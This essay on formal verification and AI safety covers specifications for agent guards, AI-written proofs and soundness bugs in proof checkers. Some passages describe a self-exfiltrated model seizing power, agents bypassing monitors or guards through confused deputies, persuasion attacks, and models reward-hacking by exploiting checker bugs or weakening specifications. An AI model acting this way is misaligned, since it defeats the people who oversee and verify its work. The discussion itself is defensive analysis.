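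Some people who want more use of proof also criticize it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls verification one important approach among several but warns against claiming too much for it. He also doubts that developers can stay safe by building only tools that answer questions, because someone can ask such a tool for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, and run the commands in a loop. This turns the tool into an agent, and safeguards designed for question-answering may not apply.

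Omohundro replied that formal methods are underrated. He argued that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will probably find and exploit every weakness in such a system. Experience with software supports him. The Little Bird's original computers were built with ordinary care, and hackers still got in easily. But his argument shows only that proofs are needed, not that they are possible. If safety depends on facts about biology that nobody knows, powerful AI may be dangerous in ways that no method, including proof, can yet prevent.

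### What ARIA changed

ARIA once hoped that powerful AI would work only behind gatekeepers, but its revised programme starts with computer security. This avoids much of Dickson's objection for now, because the world model for a program is mostly the definitions of the programming language and the chip, which people have already written down precisely.

The revised plan keeps the three parts of the original design. Ammann wants a common language for world models that would describe software, physical processes, neural networks and uncertainty together. A specification written in that language might limit the probability that an action causes harm, compared with doing nothing. The proof may be a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. For the tank, the certificate was the rule that the level stays at or below 10. For a power grid, a neural network might learn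 a function that measures how far the grid is from failure, and a small checker would confirm that the controller never lets the function's value cross a limit.

Ammann also plans for world models that turn out to be wrong. While a system runs, a monitor would compare what happens with what the model predicts. In the tank with the forgotten drain, the monitor would detect the level rising with the pump off and could open an outlet or alert an engineer. This might prevent the flood, though it would not restore the guarantee. Another part of the programme deals with trust between organisations, since a regulator who receives a proof needs a way to know that it applies to the system in use.

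Because the programme starts with security, its first results will protect against AI mostly by making AI's targets harder to attack. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* points out that secure infrastructure is worth having anyway, but that the possibility of superintelligence could justify far more of it. For instance, a model that had copied itself out of its developer's control would have more trouble seizing power if it could not break into the electricity grid. Securing such infrastructure would help whether or not anyone had solved alignment, and it requires the skills that verification specialists have.

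### Which alignment tools need these skills

The tools developers use most to align their models need little formal verification. In training from feedback, people or other models rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a network to find out what it is doing, and behavioural evaluations test how a model acts in chosen situations. These methods rely mainly on machine learning, statistics and careful experiments. They also include much of what the experts in O'Brien's survey ranked highest, since six of the top ten areas were about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

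Proofs can cover only part of a safety case or a monitor. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It might include the claim that an agent can't reach the internet, which a proof could support, and the claim that the agent wouldn't misuse its access to customer records, which needs other evidence. A monitor watches an agent's actions and blocks or reports suspicious ones. It often uses another language model to identify them, but a specialist could prove that no action reaches the outside world without passing through the monitor.

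| Dependence | Tool | Where verification skills come in |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Verified sandboxes, servers and access control | Writing the specification, structuring the proof and keeping both up to date |
| Strong | Guaranteed-safe designs | World models, specifications and certificates, together with knowledge of the physical system |
| Partial | Safety cases | Proving some of the claims and finding gaps in the argument |
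| Partial | Monitors of agents' actions | Proving that agents can't bypass the monitor, and writing exact rules where these are possible |
| Slight | Training from feedback | Building reliable checkers for tasks such as mathematics and programming |
| Slight | Interpretability | Occasionally, proving that a simplified account of a network matches its calculations |
| Slight | Behavioural evaluations | Securing the environment in which the tests run |

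## Knowledge representation and the writing of specifications

Before anyone can verify a sandbox or an access-control system, someone has to write down exactly what it must allow. Much of this work is knowledge representation, even if the people doing it don't call it that. Any programmer can write "refunds must not exceed $50", but specialist training helps more when a rule has exceptions, depends on earlier events or conflicts with another rule.

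### Exceptions, change and permission

Writing a specification starts with choosing concepts. A hospital may want to let its billing staff see a patient's identification number. If the vocabulary has a term only for the whole patient record, a rule that lets them see the number will also let them see everything else in the record.

Exceptions cause subtler mistakes. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, uses Ryanair's refund policy to test an AWS service that translates policies into logic. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions, including one for passengers the airline refused to board. The service translated both parts as rules without exceptions. Under those rules, a passenger refused boarding both was and was not entitled to a refund, so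 the solver concluded that no such passenger could exist.

A human reader treats the opening statement as a default, a conclusion that holds unless something more specific overrides it. Ordinary logic has no defaults, because adding a fact never cancels a conclusion that already follows. Specialists have developed logics in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. They also know the simpler remedy of writing every exception into the general rule, which works until someone adds an exception elsewhere without updating the rule.

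Describing change is harder than it looks. Suppose an engineer tells a reasoning program that deleting a file makes the file disappear. It doesn't follow that the other files are still there. This is the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes described in their 1969 paper. With 20 kinds of action and 100 properties, an engineer might need nearly 2,000 statements about what each action leaves unchanged. In 1991 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a neater solution, with one statement for each property:

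file f exists after an action ⇔ the action creates f, or f existed before and the action does not delete it.

That takes just 100 statements, but they are correct only if the engineer has listed everything that can change each property. If the engineer forgets that formatting a disk erases its files, the program will infer that the files still exist.

The same problem affects approvals. If a customer approves an exchange and the price then changes, the approval may no longer count. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that checks each action an AI agent proposes against rules written in Lean. The guard ties every approval to one exact proposal and one state of the records, and accepts each approval only once.

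Rules for agents must also distinguish what is required, permitted and forbidden, and specify what happens to actions that no rule mentions. The guard in *LEANGUARD* blocks these actions, while *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) lets whoever installs its guard decide. In both systems, a prohibition overrides a permission.

### A rule about deleting files

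Take the rule "an agent may delete only files it created". A first attempt in logic is

MayDelete(a, f) → Created(a, f),

which means that if agent a may delete file f, then a created f. Strictly, "only" means no more than this. The formula doesn't permit any deletions, so a guard that refused them all would satisfy it. Most people would want agents to be able to delete the files they did create, so the engineer makes the arrow point both ways:

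MayDelete(a, f) ↔ Created(a, f).

Now suppose an agent copies a contract that a lawyer wrote. The computer records the agent as the copy's creator, so the agent is allowed to delete the copy, which is harmless while the original exists. Then the lawyer deletes the original, knowing a copy exists. The rule now lets the agent destroy the only surviving version. The engineer has to decide whether the rule protects files or their contents.

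A rule that lets an agent delete any file it created can become too permissive over time if the file is shared. For example, if an agent creates a page for meeting minutes and colleagues add to it for a month, the rule still allows the agent to delete the page, including their work. The engineer could end the permission as soon as anyone else edits the file. But a computer usually infers that nobody has edited a file because no edit is recorded. If the log is missing those edits, a guard that treats missing facts as false will allow the deletion. Palumbo and colleagues treat missing facts as false, and had to add a rule against certain outgoing actions with no stated destination, because these would otherwise have passed the check on destinations. Sankar and colleagues built a guard that blocks an action if data needed for the check is missing.

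When one agent deletes something at another's request, it is unclear which of them is doing the deleting. Suppose agent B is not allowed to delete a draft that agent A created, but can ask A to delete it. If the guard checks only the agent that carries out the deletion, B can get around this restriction. Security researchers call a program tricked like A a confused deputy. The guard could instead check the agent that made the original request, but it would then need reliable evidence of where each request began.

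If the engineer chooses the more protective option each time, the rule becomes:

MayDelete(r, f) ↔ r created f, and nobody else has edited f, and f is not the only copy of someone else's work,

where r is whoever first made the request. The two versions give different answers in most of these cases:

| What the agent wants to delete | Short rule | Long rule |
|---|---|---|
| A spare copy it made of a contract | Allowed | Allowed |
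| The only surviving copy of that contract | Allowed | Refused |
| Minutes it started and colleagues extended | Allowed | Refused |
| Its own draft, because another agent asked | Allowed | Refused |
| Another agent's draft, because that agent asked | Refused | Allowed |
| Its own temporary file, in which a colleague fixed a typo | Allowed | Refused |

One English sentence leaves three choices with two options each, so it gives eight possible rules. The long rule isn't clearly the best of them, as the typo shows. If r can be a person, the long rule also lets people use an agent to delete their own files, which the English sentence forbids.

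Other rules can then conflict with this one. If agents must delete their temporary files when a task ends, the agent both must delete and may not delete the file with the corrected typo. A solver can find this contradiction if the engineer also states that anything required must be permitted. The owners of the files decide which rule should take priority.

Palumbo and colleagues had a similar problem when they wrote rules for AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on simulated tasks. When the agent was asked to delete the largest file, their guard checked its choice against a list of files. But once the agent had deleted the right file and read the list again, another file was the largest, and the guard would have let the agent delete that one too. They added a rule that refuses the deletion if a different file is the largest in any list the agent has read.

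### Symbols as an interface

If Sun is right that AI will need symbols less while people need them more, rules like these will become the main way people tell AI systems what to do. Sun calls this a move from "engine" to "interface". The argument starts from Sun's Compression Principle, which holds that every model simplifies reality and that explicit reasoning makes up for what the simplification left out. A model that keeps more detail should therefore need less explicit reasoning.

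The idea that reasoning compensates for missing information fits vision and translation, where learned models replaced hand-written rules, but it fits mathematics badly. A Sudoku puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, yet solving it still takes reasoning. Sun also writes that reasoning can't recover information that a model never contained, which is hard to reconcile with this idea.

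The claim about people matters more for safety, and it assumes that people can understand formal statements. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested that assumption on 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods. Participants judged whether a set of formal constraints would keep an agent out of harm and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. On average they were right 45 per cent of the time. They also leaned towards approval, so they were less accurate on constraints that didn't work than on those that did. In a safety review, approving a bad specification is usually a worse mistake than rejecting a good one.

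People can also misunderstand formulas they have written themselves. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of misconceptions about a logic widely used in verification, points out that the tools have no safeguard against such misunderstandings and will apply the wrong property.

A traffic light is a good interface because it has only three colours, which everyone learns as a child. Formal specifications are harder to read, so although Sun may be right that people will need formal statements, most would also need a specialist or a program that translates the logic into English. The AWS service does some of this. It shows experts the logic and gives everyone else structured English built from fixed templates, so that a language model can't introduce mistakes.

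### Translating policies automatically

Language models can already turn English policies into executable rules. For *ActPlane* (2026), GPT-5.5 translated 607 policies for AI agents into rules that an operating system can enforce. This took 34 minutes and cost about 3 cents per policy, compared with roughly $11 for an engineer. Only two policies needed a second attempt. These figures show that the rules compile, but they don't measure whether the rules mean the same as the English policies.

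Results on whether translations preserve meaning vary widely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into a planning language were correct. Newer models do much better on some tasks. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) finds that current models routinely translate goals for testing video games correctly, and attributes some of the remaining failures to ambiguous language.

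Clear English makes a big difference. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports 96.4 and 100 per cent accuracy on the strict versions of two test sets, but its developers first removed 48 per cent of the benchmark data because they found ambiguities and inconsistencies. When they turned to driving laws, the main obstacle was a lack of suitable basic terms, which are the first thing a knowledge representation specialist chooses.

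A second AI model may not catch the errors in machine translations into logic. In one test in *FOL-Proof* (2026), only 23 per cent of 3,000 such translations were correct. Two judge models accepted nearly all the correct ones, but rejected only 5 and 10 per cent of the wrong ones.

Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's policy ten times. Each translation agreed with an AI judge on every decision recorded while the model was writing it. On new tasks, three of the ten did as well as a policy written by hand, while the worst succeeded in 53 per cent of trials. Most of the failures in the main test were refusals of the same legitimate cancellation, because the translations applied to every customer a condition meant only for those relying on travel insurance. As with Ryanair's refunds, the mistake was about how a general rule relates to its special cases.

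The AWS service reduces errors by having three models translate each answer and approving it only if they agree. An and colleagues tested this on 1,689 decisions about whether an answer followed from a policy:

| | Bad answers approved (of 558) | Good answers approved (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| AWS service | 10 | 169 |
| Three AI judges, no logic | 30 | 366 |

The service let through a third as many bad answers, but it also held back 85 per cent of the good ones. A company that sends unapproved answers to its staff might accept that, though the staff would have many to handle. In a small test on the Ryanair policy, several hours of human corrections raised the number of good answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and cut the bad ones approved from two to none. That gain may be somewhat overstated, because the people making the corrections had run some of the tests while they worked.

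*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) warns against using its translations in safety-critical systems unless a qualified formal methods expert has reviewed them. This is sensible, but it means that a shortage of experts would limit their use there even when machines do all the drafting.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Translation also assumes that someone has written down what the program should do. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a 2026 post addressed to philanthropists, argues against paying a few companies to generate formally verified replacements for popular open-source programs. Their intended behaviour is partly "latent folklore knowledge", scattered over decades of emails, bug reports and tweets. An AI system wouldn't have this information, and the people who run the software might not either.

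In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds describes the difficulty of getting a specification from clients. When he asks for one, some produce two slides and others 7,000 pages of requirements. If the software behaves differently from the document, they may say the difference doesn't matter or that they changed that part six months ago. If Dodds asks whether the system should allow some unusual behaviour, they may never have thought about it. The engineers who built expert systems had the same trouble when they interviewed doctors.

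The PDF format is especially hard to specify. It has an official standard, but PDF readers also try to open files that break it, and each repairs them differently. In a large collection of PDFs, Galois could not tell whether most of the files were good or bad. After several years on a DARPA project, Galois had a formal specification that neither matched what real PDF readers did nor settled what they should do. Dodds thinks that easy proofs will let people verify every compiler and microkernel, but that they will then be stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want".

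Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who builds verified systems, thinks this difficulty will matter much less in the long run. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* explains why. Suppose the proof of an application assumes that reading the 101st item of a 100-item list returns a safe default value, but the compiler's specification allows the program to do anything in that case. Separate proofs of the application and the compiler could both succeed, and the product could still fail. A single proof covering both layers would fail, because the compiler doesn't guarantee what the application needs.

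If the combined proof succeeds, any remaining mistakes in the specification between the layers can't affect the final guarantee. An auditor has to trust only the top specification, which states what the whole system should do, and the bottom one, which describes how the lowest layer behaves. Chlipala's group has built an internet-controlled lightbulb this way, with one proof covering all its digital parts. The group also verified the software of a model garage door that opens only for the holder of a secret key.

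In a comment on the funding post, Chlipala applied this to nuclear power. Engineers might struggle to reconstruct the requirements for one piece of a plant's control software designed decades ago. He would instead have AI redesign the whole plant around the simpler goal of producing electricity safely. In *rewrite all the code all the time*, he also predicts that automation will simplify parts of the economy enough to make clear requirements much easier to collect.

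Chlipala's technical point is right, but it doesn't apply to everything Dodds describes. Separate programs use PDF to exchange documents, and nobody can redesign the billions of files that already exist. A power company can't quickly replace its plants either, and regulators can disagree widely about what "safely" means. Chlipala accepts that top-level specifications will stay difficult. The deletion rule is one of these, so verifying the operating system and the chip beneath it would not help anyone decide what to do about shared files.

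Another comment on the funding post gives a better example for Chlipala's side. Linux is hard to specify, but it is easy to state that no program in a sandbox may write to a file outside it. Security therefore offers plenty of work that can be done without first recovering old requirements. Replacing an old hospital system does require that step, because somebody has to find out what the staff rely on.

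### Principles in plain language

Perhaps agents don't need formal rules. A capable model that understands "don't destroy other people's work" would probably spare the meeting minutes, even if its developers had never thought about shared files. Models are also getting better at following written instructions. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) gave two models an airline's rules in plain English. In 52 per cent of tasks, GPT-4o broke a rule that software could have enforced, while GPT-5 did so in 20 per cent. Today's models are more capable, so they would probably do better.

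Some requirements also translate poorly into formulas. For the rule that an agent shouldn't offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, Hong and colleagues suggest a precise substitute: block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule would fail customers who ask in any other words. They found similar problems with requirements about tone, made-up information and the order of steps in a conversation.

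Even the rules that software can enforce may not need a specialist. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for agents in customer service, cars and medical records, and judged that software could enforce 93 of them. All but five of those needed only simple checks that any competent programmer can write, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer. This is the best evidence that narrow business agents can do without experts in logic, although an AI model wrote the medical rules and real hospitals may have more complicated ones.

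Plain language is less adequate when a mistake is irreversible or someone is trying to cause one, because obeying a rule almost every time is then not enough. Sankar and colleagues tested five small models, with and without an external guard, against users' attempts to talk them into harmful actions. The attacks succeeded 57.9 per cent of the time without the guard and 5.9 per cent with it. These models are far weaker than the best ones, but an external guard doesn't depend on the model resisting persuasion.

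In that test, the guard had permission only to read records, so success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. In an ordinary customer service test, where the guard had 45 hand-checked rules, success fell only from 72.7 to 70.9 per cent. Hong and colleagues found slightly higher success with guards, perhaps because an agent that gets a clear refusal can try something else. The quality of the rules therefore seems to matter at least as much as the decision to use them.

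Formal rules also give the same answer every time. *LPG* (2026) reports that the accuracy of some fast AI guards changed by up to 7.4 percentage points when researchers changed only the order of the policies. But a formal rule that is wrong will repeat its error. One of the translated airline policies blocked the same legitimate cancellation in all five trials, whereas a language model might have got it right in some of them.

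Developers can combine deep learning with explicit knowledge representation. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji and Wang, 2026) used a language model to estimate facts about a request and its reply, then applied hand-written logical rules to decide whether the reply broke the policy. This cut unsafe replies from 22.0 to 0.5 per cent, while having a language model make the whole judgement cut them to 6.0 per cent. The rules can't correct a fact that the language model gets wrong, but a reviewer can see which fact led to the decision.

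Finding hidden choices in a rule is useful even if nobody writes a formula. In a test of contract reviews, *PolicyGuard* (2026) found that making the policy's wording more explicit raised accuracy from 76.1 to 84.4 per cent. Someone who notices the problem with shared files can write the answer as an English instruction as well as in logic. This part of the specialists' skill is the hardest to replace with better instruction-following, because a model can't reliably follow a decision that nobody has made.

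## How much of the specialists' work AI can now do

Verification specialists notice the hidden choices in a rule, and they also write proofs. Projects such as seL4 needed very long proofs, and AI systems have since become very good at writing them. Whether a shortage of specialists still matters therefore depends on how much of their other work needs people.

### Who did what in the xv6 project

Verification involves six main tasks: choosing what to prove, modelling the system, writing the specification, finding the proof, checking it, and maintaining it as the code changes. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a project in which people and AI shared these tasks. The two MIT researchers took 102 days to verify xv6, a small operating system used for teaching, with Claude Code agents.

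| Task | What it meant for xv6 | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to prove | The console shows only what the user's commands should produce | The researchers |
| Modelling the system | A mathematical description of the processors, memory, disk and power failures | The researchers, starting from an official model of the processor |
| Writing the specification | The final theorem, and what each layer of software must do | The researchers, with agents drafting the inner layers |
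| Finding the proof | 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of code | Mostly agents |
| Checking the proof | Confirming every step | Rocq |
| Maintaining the proof | Updating it when the code changes | Whoever changes xv6 next |

Even if both researchers worked on nothing else, the xv6 proof took 204 person-days, or about 0.56 person-years. seL4 is only slightly larger and took about 20 person-years, so the xv6 project verified roughly 27 times as many lines per person-year. The xv6 proof also covers the finished machine code, down to the details of the processor. But it does not show that one program can't leak data to another, a guarantee the developers of a sandbox for AI agents would want.

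The two researchers planned the approach in detail, were heavily involved in designing the intermediate layers, and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper. Both had verified systems software for years before agents could help, so the project doesn't show that beginners could have done the same.

The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash it, and a bug in the official model of the processor. The attempt at a proof exposed the mistake in the model, unlike in the water tank example, where the drain was forgotten.

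### Mathematics with a one-line goal

AI's most impressive formal proofs are in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected a computer-checked version to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote one in 11 days in August 2026. The computer-checked proof is 13 million lines of Lean.

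According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the theorem. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told the agents which parts to do first. But the agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument, built on Lean's main library of mathematics, and adapted 106 files from earlier human-led projects.

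People also organised the work. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University that maps the dependencies between theorems.

The agents wrote the statements of about 29,500 intermediate theorems as well as the proofs. Some statements were false as written, and one passed an agent's review before another agent found a counterexample. Such mistakes slowed the work but could not make the final result wrong, just as mistakes in the middle of Chlipala's combined proofs of whole systems don't affect the final guarantee.

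Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups took 24 days and involved more people. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes engineers and mathematicians directing dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 contributors, including eight mathematical contributors, and includes the blueprint given to the agents at the start. The work uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, and one argument needed a different approach.

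Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the AI proof of the theorem, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. That seems right, and it's a good reason to expect AI to handle very long software proofs too.

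Software such as a company's payment system lacks two things that helped in these projects: a published paper proof to work from and a one-line statement of what to prove. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* adds that proofs in mathematics tend to be deep and rest on few assumptions, while proofs about computer security are wide and shallow and may rest on many. An agent that can prove Fermat's Last Theorem can probably prove each of these shallow statements, but someone still has to check that the assumptions are true.

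### Success rates on software

In 2025, AI models writing verified software clearly had the most trouble with the proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an earlier result in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent of tasks in one Lean benchmark and correct specifications for 52.3 per cent, but completed only 4.9 per cent of the proofs.

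Newer results are far better. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained a model by rewarding it when a program verifier accepted its work. The model's success rate rose from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent on the DafnyBench benchmark and from 56.3 to 100 per cent on SWE-Proof. It also improved on three sets of problems it had not trained on, including one in a proof language that was new to it.

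Agents can also prove lemmas from expert-level libraries. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes an agent that tries a proof, reads the error message and tries again. Its main target was Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that share memory. Kaashoek and Zeldovich adapted Iris's ideas for xv6. The agent proved every lemma that the researchers gave it, without help from an expert in the proof assistant. However, Iris's designers had already chosen the lemmas, which was a large part of their work.

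Category Labs spent four person-weeks in July 2025 on a Rocq proof that any transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. In *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the company estimates that AI agents would now do more than 95 per cent of that proof and cut the time to less than a week.

Large codebases are harder, because a change in one file can break proofs in others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 projects based on real software, with 2,705 specifications in total, and asked them to write both the code and the proofs. A project counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification in it. The best agent solved 27 projects, and ten were not solved by any agent.

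Ye and colleagues found that the agents tended to prove each specification separately instead of building up the shared lemmas they needed. On the harder projects, the agents also rewrote code in ways that broke existing proofs. Both are planning problems, and agents have been getting better at planning, so the best score of 63 per cent may soon be beaten.

But this benchmark leaves out much of a specialist's work, because people had already approved the specifications. Agents could submit a proof that no program could meet a specification, and these proofs exposed errors that manual review had missed.

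### A sorting routine that returns nothing

A specification that no program can meet usually attracts attention, because every attempt at a proof fails. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. Suppose that an engineer asks an AI system for a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order. In symbols, for any two positions i and j in the output,

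if i < j, then output[i] ≤ output[j].

A routine that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no positions to check. The proof takes one line, and the checker correctly accepts it.

Adding requirements one at a time rules out some wrong programs but lets others through:

| What the specification requires | Output it permits for the input 3, 1, 1 |
|---|---|
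| The output is in order | An empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It is in order, as long as the input, and contains the same values, however often | 1, 3, 3 |
| It is in order and contains each value exactly as often as the input | 1, 1, 3 only |

The last version is correct for plain numbers, but it may still be too weak for invoices sorted by date. If two invoices have the same date, an accountant may want them to stay in their original order, but the specification permits either order. It also doesn't limit how long the routine takes.

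A specification can also be trivially true because its condition never applies. If it begins "when the list has more than ten items and fewer than five", every program satisfies it. This can happen by accident when two conditions in different files contradict each other.

The xv6 theorem has a milder version of this weakness. It only limits what the system may print, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge this, and point out that anyone can run the system and type a command to check that it prints output.

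Errors of this kind can reach published software. Symbolic Software (2026) examined libcrux, a verified cryptography library from the company Cryspen, and reported two errors in the mathematical specification of an encryption method and one in a correctness proof. The report is one side of a bitter dispute. Cryspen had written that nobody had found bugs in the verified code, which could be true despite the first two errors because they were in the specification, not the code.

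AI can help find weak specifications. An agent could write a hundred deliberately wrong sorting routines and try to prove that each one meets the specification. Any successful proof would reveal a gap in the specification. This works well when everyone agrees which routines are wrong, but an agent that knows nothing about the accountant using the routine can't decide whether the order of two invoices matters.

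### Assumptions outside the proof

Even a good specification may not cover all the software that runs. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* discusses the gap between real software and the formal model that a proof is about. One reply is that programmers can avoid this gap by writing software in the proof assistant's own language, which leaves only the compiler to trust.

The program lean-zip, which handles compressed files, follows that approach, but it still had two bugs that the proofs did not cover. According to *Who watches the watchers*, one was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The other was in lean-zip itself, which read a file's stated size and passed it on without checking it, so an attacker could stop the program from working.

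A proof can also introduce an assumption. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a proof a few lines long that Lean marked as correct. Lean's logical definition of one text operation did not match the compiled code for it, and the company used the mismatch to derive a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

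Lean can list the axioms, or assumptions, that a proof relies on, and the short proof's list included a warning sign, trust in the compiler. Anthropic's long proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it could not have used the trick. A reader who knows to ask for the list can catch the problem in seconds, but a novice who sees only the tick marks would probably miss it.

### Faults in the checkers

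In 2026, Lean's developers fixed several soundness bugs, which are faults that let a checker accept a proof of something false. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found one in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not affect Lean's recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

A more serious bug came to light the same week, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof although it was invalid. The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the fault, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

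That bug could also defeat the recommended procedure. According to Lean's release notes, an independent checker called nanoda did not have the bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Running two checkers is still much safer than running one, but it protects less against someone who studies both.

Other tools have similar faults. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports confirmed soundness bugs in Z3, Rocq, Kani and Verus, but none in ACL2, after an AI model was used to examine the five verification tools. Donaldson doubts that such bugs matter much in practice, a view that is most convincing when the person writing the proof is honest.

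The risk is greater when an AI system is rewarded during training whenever a checker accepts its proof. A model that finds a soundness bug would earn the reward without proving anything, and training would make it more likely to exploit the bug again. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, one participant in a wager bets that models will exploit such bugs, because this kind of training has consistently produced models that cheat.

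Researchers have started to add further checks. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) uses agents to prove that time-critical systems meet their deadlines. Rocq must accept each proof, and a separate program then looks for forbidden commands and confirms that the agent changed nothing outside the proof except to import trusted libraries. These checks reject some valid proofs, and the separate program is one more piece of software that users have to trust.

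Checking needs fewer specialists than the other tasks because everybody can share the same checkers. A dozen experts who improve Lean's core make every Lean proof more trustworthy, but specifications written for one bank may be of little use to another.

### Keeping a proof up to date

AI-written proofs can be difficult to maintain. When the Fermat project moved to a newer version of Lean and its library, 26 per cent of the 29,511 proof files changed and 19 per cent needed individual repair. About two in five theorem statements in the files repeated one from another file word for word. These figures come from Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic published. The assessment also describes the proof as unreadable as mathematics.

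Agents could do most of these repairs, so the untidiness may not matter much while agents are available. They can also produce tidier work. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a 16-million-line library based on a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry. The library is designed for reuse, and labels link every statement to the original text.

Software verification has to deal with changing specifications, a problem that is rare in mathematics. If a bank raises a payment limit and the old proof fails, somebody must decide whether the code is wrong or the requirement is out of date. An agent allowed to edit both could hide the failure by weakening the specification. ProsaBuddy's rule against changes outside the proof prevents this, but a bank must sometimes change its requirements, so a person has to approve those changes.

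### Fewer specialists or more

One view is that cheap proofs let a few specialists do the work of many. How far this goes depends on how much of the work was proof in the first place. In an invented project, a specialist spends 100 days:

| Task | Days |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to prove | 10 |
| Modelling the system | 15 |
| Writing the specification | 20 |
| Finding the proof | 40 |
| Checking it | 5 |
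| Maintaining it | 10 |

If agents find the proof, 60 of the 100 days remain, and the specialist can take on 100/60 ≈ 1.7 times as many projects. If agents also do nine-tenths of the modelling, checking and maintenance, 33 days remain, and the specialist can take on about three times as many. The increase can't exceed 100/30 ≈ 3.3 times until AI also speeds up the first task and the specification, which together take 30 days.

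The comparison between seL4 and xv6 suggests a much larger gain for some projects, a 27-fold reduction in effort per line. Operating systems may be an unusually favourable case, though, because computer scientists have spent decades working out what an operating system should do.

The opposite view is that cheap proofs raise the demand for specialists. If each project takes a third of the time but customers order five times as many, the work for specialists grows by two-thirds. Linux is an extreme example, because nobody would order the 69,000 person-years of work that it would need at seL4's rate. At the rate of the xv6 project, it would take

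30,000,000 / 6,657 × 0.56 ≈ 2,500 person-years.

At $250,000 a year per specialist, that is about $630 million, not including the cost of the agents' computing. A large company or a government might be able to afford it, but the field may not have enough specialists. Like the estimate based on seL4's rate, this one assumes that the work grows only in proportion to the amount of code.

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* draws on both views, arguing that funders should increase both the number of experts and the number of critical systems each expert can secure. The post warns that novices will struggle to tell valuable work from "proofslop", its word for proofs that look impressive but provide little assurance.

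In AI safety, the number of people needed to write and judge specifications depends on what is being verified. Thousands of companies could use the same verified sandbox, so a small team could write its specification and a few outsiders could review it. Rules about what an agent may do inside a hospital or a law firm differ from place to place, so they would require many more people who can judge specifications, though these people may not need to know how to write a proof.

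Having agents write proofs could also deprive novices of the practice that teaches them that judgement. A student who tries to prove the absolute-value function correct fails, looks for the reason and discovers overflow. If an agent attempts the proof and adds the missing condition, the student may never notice that there was a choice. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to inspect the agents' proofs, but they already knew from years of practice which abstractions make a proof manageable.

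This worry is plausible but hard to test so far, because agents have been good at these proofs for only about a year. Agents could also give novices a different kind of practice. A student who had to spend a week on each proof could try only a few specifications in a term. With an agent, the same student could write a specification for a sorting routine, see that a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and try ten better versions, all in one morning.

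## How a thinned field rebuilds its expertise

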